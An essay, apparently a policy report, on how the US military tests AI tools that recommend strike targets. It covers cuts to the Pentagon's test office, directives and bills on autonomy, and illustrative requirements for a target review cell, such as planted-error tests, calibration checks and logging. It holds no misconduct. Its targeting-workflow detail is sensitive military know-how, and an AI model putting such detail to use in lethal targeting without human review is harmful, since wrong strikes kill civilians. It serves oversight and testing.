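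The manual also tells testers to examine whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it can handle, and whether they notice when it behaves unexpectedly. This is close to a direct test of calibrated trust, and few of the laboratory experiments tested it this well. The manual's example metrics for models are less helpful because accuracy, precision and recall don't measure whether confidence scores are calibrated.

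The manual, as issued in December 2024, excluded generative AI, which includes language models, until methods for testing it matured, so the manual did not cover the models on GenAI.mil.

The services also don't reliably reuse each other's test results. Each service decides for itself how many trials are enough and which attacks to test, according to Courtney. If the Air Force has certified software that predicts engine failures, the Navy can ignore that work and start again when it adapts the software to ship turbines. Some repetition makes sense because ships differ from aircraft, but disregarding the earlier evidence wastes tests that are already scarce.

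The office that oversees operational testing has shrunk. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered it to remove "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", in the words of the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, found that the cuts reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had to take on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

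According to GAO, the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives the starting figure as 126. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

Members of Congress who oppose the cuts complained to the secretary in an August letter that the testing office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Some officers can presumably still read classified results, but planners say they also need the trust of allies, legislators and the public, who now have less evidence on which to base it.

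These figures concern weapons programmes in general, and much decision-support software never appears on the office's list. Oversight of AI also looks thin. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts that month. GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. In three cases, respondents weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected projects can't be used to estimate a rate for all 378, but the people running a project should know whether its output will be monitored.

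The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, may help. It requires AI systems to be reliable under given conditions and robust outside them. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and it called for a test range if Congress provides the money. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor directs funding to it. This is a little unfair, because the memorandum does specify who must write the methods, though it leaves open who will have the staff to apply them every month.

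The new approach also brings testing of advanced models in-house, whereas the previous administration relied on voluntary tests through a civilian standards body, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains. Military testers can use classified data and realistic missions, but they work for a department whose leaders have called testing a blocker.

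### Whether delay or haste costs more lives

The case for speed is serious. GAO found in 2025 that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years in 2019. The defence secretary now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He is right that waiting has risks, because soldiers keep using the old method, which also makes mistakes. The target database that mislabelled the Minab school, for example, had an automated replacement that was years late.

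Haste creates its own risks. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust and bypass a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped. They also warn that fluent recommendations may make operators defer too much. The experiments give more support to the second worry, at least where people can't check the advice. It is also the more dangerous one, because following a bad tool can kill the wrong people, while ignoring a tool wastes money.

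A rough calculation shows how the two harms compare. Suppose a staff makes 1,000 decisions a month and gets 5 per cent of them wrong with its present method. A new tool has an 80 per cent chance of cutting errors to 2 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of a hidden fault that raises them to 15 per cent. A test would reveal any such fault, and the staff would then keep its present method.

| Policy | Expected errors in a year |
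|---|---|
| Never adopt the tool | 600 |
| Adopt it at once | 552 |
| Test for one month, then decide | 336 |
| Test for six months, then decide | 456 |

On these figures, adopting the tool untested is slightly better than refusing it, and testing it first is better than either if the test takes less than ten months. Users might discover the fault themselves. That would make immediate adoption look better, but only if somebody recorded the errors.

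The result depends on the staff keeping the tool for a year. If a new model replaces it every month, a one-month test takes up its entire useful life, and the staff never benefits. Courtney reports that security approval alone routinely takes three to six months. The 30-day rule therefore creates much of the conflict between speed and testing that its supporters complain about. A headquarters could keep a well-tested model for six months and skip several releases, unless a new one was so much better that waiting would do more harm than the risk of adopting it with less testing.

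Courtney suggests matching the test to the danger: 72 hours of automated checks for administrative chatbots, 15 days for tools such as intelligence aids that another service has already certified, and the full process for targeting. This is sensible, but the boundaries between these categories are hard to draw. An outdated intelligence record led to the strike on the school, and software that maintains such records might well count as an intelligence aid rather than a targeting tool.

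Faster testing would satisfy both sides better than less testing. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, says in its *2025 Annual Report* that testing must adapt to complex software and use data from a system's whole life. Cutting the office's staff makes that harder. It is also not clear that testing caused the Pentagon's delays. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its leading AI projects, months after it gave a board the power to waive testing rules.

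More tests would not help if nobody acted on the results, as happened with Patriot before the invasion of Iraq.

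## From findings to engineering requirements

A bad test result is easy to ignore if nobody decided beforehand what would count as failing. A tester cannot measure a requirement like "operators should trust the system". If the requirement is that operators accept fewer than one in ten of the system's wrong recommendations, a tester can count how many they accept and fail the system if the rate is too high.

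Konaev and colleagues describe an engineering approach in which developers set requirements for features that support trust, build those features, and certify them through testing. Their example is a soldier driving in a partly unmanned convoy, who needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. Engineers can build a function that explains this in the driver's own terms. But Konaev and colleagues also quote a Center for Naval Analyses report, which points out that trust "is not an innate trait of the system". One staff may rely on the software sensibly while another using the same software approves everything, so some of the requirements have to cover the people who use it.

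### What the rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Some of its requirements are much easier to test than others.

| Duty | Can a tester measure it? |
|---|---|
| The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators" | Yes. Show operators a screen and ask what they must do and what the system will do next |
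| It must "provide transparent feedback on system status" | Yes. Cut a sensor feed and time how long operators take to notice |
| It must give "clear procedures" for switching functions on and off | Yes. Time operators doing it |
| Technologies and data sources must be "explainable by relevant personnel" | Partly. Ask staff to explain past outputs, but the directive sets no standard for a good answer |
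| Testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" that the system works as expected | Only once someone sets a number |
| Commanders and operators must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No, because the directive does not define "appropriate" |

The duty about explanation requires technology that staff can explain, but the technology need not explain itself. A classifier built from written rules could satisfy the duty without showing the operator any reasons, while a language model that writes fluent reasons could fail it if nobody on the staff can say where those reasons came from.

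People disagree about what the directive's duty on human judgment means. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says it does not require a weapon to operate with a human in the loop. But *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news site NOTUS, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

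The directive makes a senior research official responsible for priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it does not set those thresholds itself. The services must certify that operators have had training in what a system can do. They must also watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that require new tests.

These duties apply only to weapon systems. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that cue possible targets to an operator and rank the targets already selected, so the duties cover cueing software inside a missile launcher. They may not cover similar software on a headquarters computer, even though a wrong cue from either could kill the same people.

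The directive may be about to change. In June 2026 the White House memorandum on AI gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* marked the week that deadline passed. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision since, but Congress may have seen one, because the secretary must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days.

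CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that selects targets and directs weapons at them. This would close only part of the gap, because the proposed definition is still limited to software that acts "without further intervention by a human operator". A tool whose recommendations a person approves would remain outside it.

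The House bill *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* goes further. A House Armed Services subcommittee text from May 2026 would give the Pentagon a year to write rules for AI that supports or recommends decisions about using force. The rules would have to cover testing, training, override mechanisms, audit records and what happens when a model changes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change". He points out that in conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another. A tool that does their work removes those checks unless someone deliberately restores them.

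The Senate's version would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses AI to plan attacks, but NOTUS notes that it doesn't specify what those levels are. This version would therefore write the directive's least testable phrase into law.

Other frameworks cover military AI in general, including advisory software. Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, makes named senior officers answerable for responsible AI in their parts of the ministry. NATO's 2021 principles closely resemble the American ones, and India's 2024 framework lists reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. The European Defence Agency, which helps EU countries develop military technology together, published a white paper on trustworthy defence AI in 2025. A principle such as transparency is a reasonable place to start, but engineers can't test a system against it until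 someone specifies what the user must be able to see and how quickly.

The White House memorandum comes closer to a specification because it defines its terms. It defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", but an engineer still has to specify the required performance and the conditions.

### A specification for a target review cell

Suppose a tool combines imagery with intelligence records and recommends 200 targets a day to a cell of five reviewers, who each work eight hours. That leaves 12 minutes of reviewer time per recommendation. Reviewers accept each recommendation, reject it or ask for another look, and a commander decides about the targets they accept. A wrong strike is again nine times as bad as a missed target.

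The thresholds below are illustrative. A real programme would have to choose its own.

| Requirement | Finding behind it | Illustrative threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores match observed accuracy | People relied on an aid appropriately once they knew its true reliability | At most 5 points too high in any set of conditions | Compare scores with known answers |
| Every record shows its age and source | An outdated record led to the strike at Minab | Every record | Load records with no date and see whether the tool blocks them |
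| Reviewers record their own judgement first | A first answer gives them something to compare with the advice, but the evidence is thin | They abandon at most 5% of right first answers | Half the cell judges first and half does not |
| The tool can return no answer | Some leading models guess at over half the questions they can't answer | At least 95% of answers right, at most 35% of real targets withheld | Run it on cases with known answers, some of them unanswerable |
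| The tool warns outside tested conditions | Early Maven models reportedly did very badly in new terrain | Warnings on 95% of untested cases and 2% of ordinary ones | Keep one kind of terrain from the developers, then use it |
| Training includes planted errors | People miss more errors when a system is consistently accurate | Reviewers accept under 10% of them | Plant 61 errors and allow two acceptances |
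| Logs record accepted and rejected advice | Central Command could not say whether AI had helped with a particular strike | An outsider can reconstruct 95% of decisions | Draw 59 at random and reconstruct them all |
| A new model triggers a retest | A change of format alone made some people accept more advice | The cell accepts no more wrong advice than before | Repeat the planted-error test |

### What the tool has to show

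To check the confidence scores, testers take flags marked at about 90 per cent in each set of conditions and count how many are right. With 140 flags, they can measure that rate to within about five percentage points. This test is fairly lenient, because a tool whose scores are exactly five points too high would still pass about half the time. A buyer worried about strikes near towns should pay to test more flags there than in open country.

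The tool should show when someone last confirmed, from new evidence, what a building was used for. Analysts looked at the Minab site several times without anyone correcting the database, so a "last reviewed" date might have wrongly reassured the cell. The tool should also show the source and any remark about the place in other databases. This is harder than displaying a date, because somebody has to connect the databases.

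Officers in a hurry bypass warnings. The specification can make this harder by requiring the system to block any target whose record has no confirmed date until a named officer overrides the block and types a reason. The system logs each override, so anyone who checks the log can see if an officer overrode 60 blocks in a morning.

The simplest warning about untested conditions needs no AI. The tool compares the season, terrain and sensor of a new image with a list of the combinations that testers have tried, and displays a warning if, for example, nobody has tried this camera over snow. Statistical methods can also check for images unlike those in the training set, which may catch a new type of camouflage. Neither approach will catch a good decoy, because it looks like an ordinary tank.

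False warnings matter here as much as they did to the F-16 pilots, whose system had to put not interfering ahead of saving lives. The cell would see about four false warnings a day at a false-warning rate of 2 per cent, but at 30 per cent it would see 60 and soon stop reading the warnings.

### What the reviewers have to do

Reviewers who must judge before they see the tool's advice need to see some unflagged objects as well as flagged ones, with every box and score hidden. If they see only flagged objects, they already know the tool's advice.

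If the cell adds one unflagged object for every four flagged ones, its daily queue grows from 200 to 250 objects and the time to review each falls from 12 minutes to under 10. Reviewers will occasionally find a target that the tool missed, and the unit has almost no other way to measure how often the tool misses targets.

This requirement also has the weakest evidence, because none of the military experiments on advice tested whether answering first helps. The test in the table would show whether it does. If answering first makes no difference, the unit should drop the requirement and spend the time checking sources.

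Planting errors gives testers enough known errors to measure how often reviewers accept them. If the tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the cell sees only about four natural errors a day, and nobody may ever find out which outputs were wrong. If reviewers accept at most two of 61 planted errors, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true acceptance rate is below 10 per cent. If reviewers accept none, 29 planted errors are enough for the same confidence, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

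Choosing how often to plant errors is difficult. The cell needs about three days to work through 610 recommendations containing 61 hidden errors. But a cell that meets an error in every ten recommendations will become suspicious and do better in the test than in service. Spreading the same 61 errors out to one in every 50 recommendations makes the test more realistic but lengthens it to about 15 days. Airports have long done something similar by projecting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

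Planting false items is riskier in targeting than in luggage screening, though. Anyone who plants false targets in live work has to make certain that none can reach the commander. It is safer to use recorded cases from past weeks and present them exactly like live ones. Reviewers also need to find out afterwards which errors they accepted, so that the exercise trains them as well as measuring their performance.

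A useful log records what the screen showed, what the reviewer decided, how long the decision took and, when it is known, the outcome. With only the acceptances, a unit can calculate how often its reviewers agree with the tool, but that figure is of little use by itself. With outcomes, the unit can also measure calibration and use real mistakes in later training.

### Testing person and machine together

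A tool's accuracy in the laboratory, say 90 per cent, doesn't determine how many wrong targets get past the cell. The glossary of the Department of Defense directive reflects this by listing human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, likewise says that users should consider the strengths and limits of the human-machine team "as a single system".

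Suppose the same tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them correct, and the cell tries two versions of the screen. The plain version shows the recommendation and its sources. The persuasive version adds a confident paragraph of reasons.

| | Plain screen | Persuasive screen |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score on a questionnaire, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Recommendations accepted | 805 | 953 |
| Right advice rejected | 135 of 900 | 27 of 900 |
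| Wrong advice accepted | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Decisions correct | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| Cost, with a wrong strike nine times as bad | 495 | 747 |

A programme manager would choose the persuasive screen based on the questionnaire, how often reviewers followed the advice, or the share of correct decisions. The share of correct decisions is higher with this screen because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, and reviewers accept more of the right ones. But they also approve twice as many wrong targets. The persuasive screen is the better choice only if a wrong strike is less than 2.7 times as bad as a missed target.

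The specification therefore has to score the right advice that reviewers reject separately from the wrong advice that they accept. Somebody with the authority to decide has to say how much worse one is than the other. On these figures, neither screen should go into service, because reviewers accept far more than 10 per cent of the wrong advice with either.

Konaev and colleagues list several ways to measure trust, including questionnaires, brain activity and whether people follow a system's advice. All of these measures can rise when a screen becomes more convincing, even if the tool has not improved. A questionnaire probably wouldn't detect the problem, since trust scores in the West Point experiment did not predict who followed wrong advice.

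A questionnaire can still help to find out why something has gone wrong, but its results shouldn't determine whether a tool passes. Reviewers who do well with a tool but say they distrust it may stop using it once it is optional, so it is worth asking them why.

Joint tests of the model and the cell using it matter most when the model changes. Suppose the old model was wrong 5 per cent of the time, mostly in snow, and the cell had learned this and caught four in five of its errors. The new model is wrong only 3 per cent of the time, but its errors are unfamiliar and the cell catches three in ten. The share of recommendations that are wrong and accepted rises from 1 per cent to 2.1 per cent, so about twice as many bad targets reach the commander, even though a test of the model alone would show a large improvement.

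The cell will probably learn how the new model behaves eventually, if it receives any feedback. Until then, it could work more slowly or use the new model only for the less dangerous targets. All this assumes that the unit knows the model has changed. The White House memorandum helps by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

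### Where the requirements conflict

If each explanation takes two minutes to read, it uses a sixth of the 12 minutes the cell has for each recommendation, which leaves enough time to check the recommendation. If the war speeds up and the tool sends 1,000 recommendations a day, reviewers have 2.4 minutes for each, and a two-minute explanation leaves only 24 seconds for checking. An explanation screen that passed its test at the slower pace might then do harm.

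Testers should therefore run the joint test at the fastest pace the unit expects, and the specification should define what happens if the pace goes higher. The tool could hold back its lowest-ranked targets, or the unit could add reviewers. The tool could also show explanations only when they might change the decision. For example, it could omit them for a target it puts at 30 per cent, which needs another look whatever the explanation.

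A tool that withholds its less certain answers finds fewer targets. Suppose it assesses 1,000 possible targets. It is right about 97 per cent of the 600 it is most certain of, 85 per cent of the next 200 and 60 per cent of the last 200. The figures below assume that the cell accepts every answer the tool gives and that nobody reviews those it withholds.

| The tool answers | Right | Wrong | Real targets withheld | Cost if a wrong strike is 9 times as bad | Cost if it is twice as bad |
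|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 872 | 128 | 0 | 1,152 | 256 |
| The most certain 800 | 752 | 48 | 120 | 552 | 216 |
| The most certain 600 | 582 | 18 | 290 | 452 | 326 |

With the higher weight, the tool should withhold answers on 400 of the 1,000, but it should answer 200 of those with the lower weight. A supplier can't know which weight is right. If the specification limited only errors, a supplier could easily pass by building a tool that hardly ever answers, so the specification also limits how many real targets the tool may withhold. The Department of Defense directive likewise states that, for weapons, minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

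The commander should choose the setting. CSET recommends that commanders decide when and where their forces may use such a tool, and prepare those forces to adjust it as conditions and risk tolerance change. Withholding a target does not necessarily mean losing it, because the cell can send a drone.

Logging conflicts with security. An enemy who obtained a complete log of the tool's mistakes could learn which decoys work, in what weather, and which intelligence sources led to each target. But the people who most need to know about the mistakes are often outside the cell. Developers need to fix the model, other units need to avoid repeating the mistakes, and allies need some reason to believe the output.

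Part of the answer is to share different information with different groups. The full log can stay on the cell's network, while other units receive the error rates for each set of conditions and a description of each new type of mistake. Developers need the images, so some of them will need clearances. Keeping no log would protect the secret poorly, because the enemy can still discover which decoys work by trying them.

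Logs also affect how reviewers behave. If a commander uses the logs to find someone to blame, a reviewer is safest agreeing with the tool, because approving a wrong target that the software recommended looks more excusable than rejecting a correct one. The logs would then show very high agreement, which could easily be mistaken for trust.

### Who does the work in a unit

A busy cell needs someone to run these tests and read the logs. CSET proposes that military units designate a responsible AI officer, modeled on their existing safety officers and accident reporting. The officer would teach the unit about its tools, pass on new information, report incidents to a higher authority, and keep records of the system's flaws and the users' mistakes.

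CSET also wants operators in lethal operations to pass an examination specific to their role, and units to be certified regularly. The planted-error test would suit both. An examination on how neural networks work would be easier to write but would be a much weaker measure of whether the candidate can spot a bad target.

A responsible AI officer who depends on the commander for promotion may hesitate to report that the commander's staff approved 80 wrong targets. The House Armed Services Committee bill tries to address this with a department-wide programme through which troops, civilians and contractors could report problems in good faith to a designated official without facing retaliation. For the most serious problems, the department would have to confirm that the fix was in place before it continued using the system.

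The bill sensibly counts near misses as incidents, since they are much more common than disasters. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes harm, leaves its approved limits, performs badly or could have done serious harm. Because this definition covers only what the system does, it arguably excludes cases where officers skip a check in the mistaken belief that the software does it, as some staff reportedly did before the strike at Minab. CSET's records would include such cases, since they cover users' mistakes.

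The usual objection to these duties is that they slow fielding. The CSIS paper argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from every engagement while the United States deliberates. The White House memorandum that requires reliable systems also orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The House bill sets a goal of making new AI systems available within 30 days of their public release, and the progress measures it requires for this goal all track time.

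The tests are quite short for the review cell, though. Measuring confidence scores in 20 sets of conditions takes 2,800 flags, or about 47 hours at a minute each. The planted-error test takes three to 15 days, depending on how realistic it is. The unit could finish both within a month if it already had a bank of cases with known answers. Building that bank is slow and expensive, and the unit must keep adding new cases because reviewers remember old ones and developers may end up training on them. But the unit can build the bank before the next model arrives. The 30-day goal also applies only to shared platforms that serve many parts of the department, so the bill would not require anyone to rush a targeting tool.

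William Bender, a retired Air Force general, makes a better version of the objection in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He supports oversight, but expects the difficulty to be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as the technology improves. Rules do tend to stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. A requirement that reviewers spend ten minutes on each target might save lives when the tool is wrong one time in ten. If the tool improves until it is wrong one time in a thousand, the same requirement might only delay the response to a missile launcher.

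Each requirement could therefore include a condition for removing it. A step would be removed if the cell did equally well with and without it in two successive joint tests large enough to show a difference.
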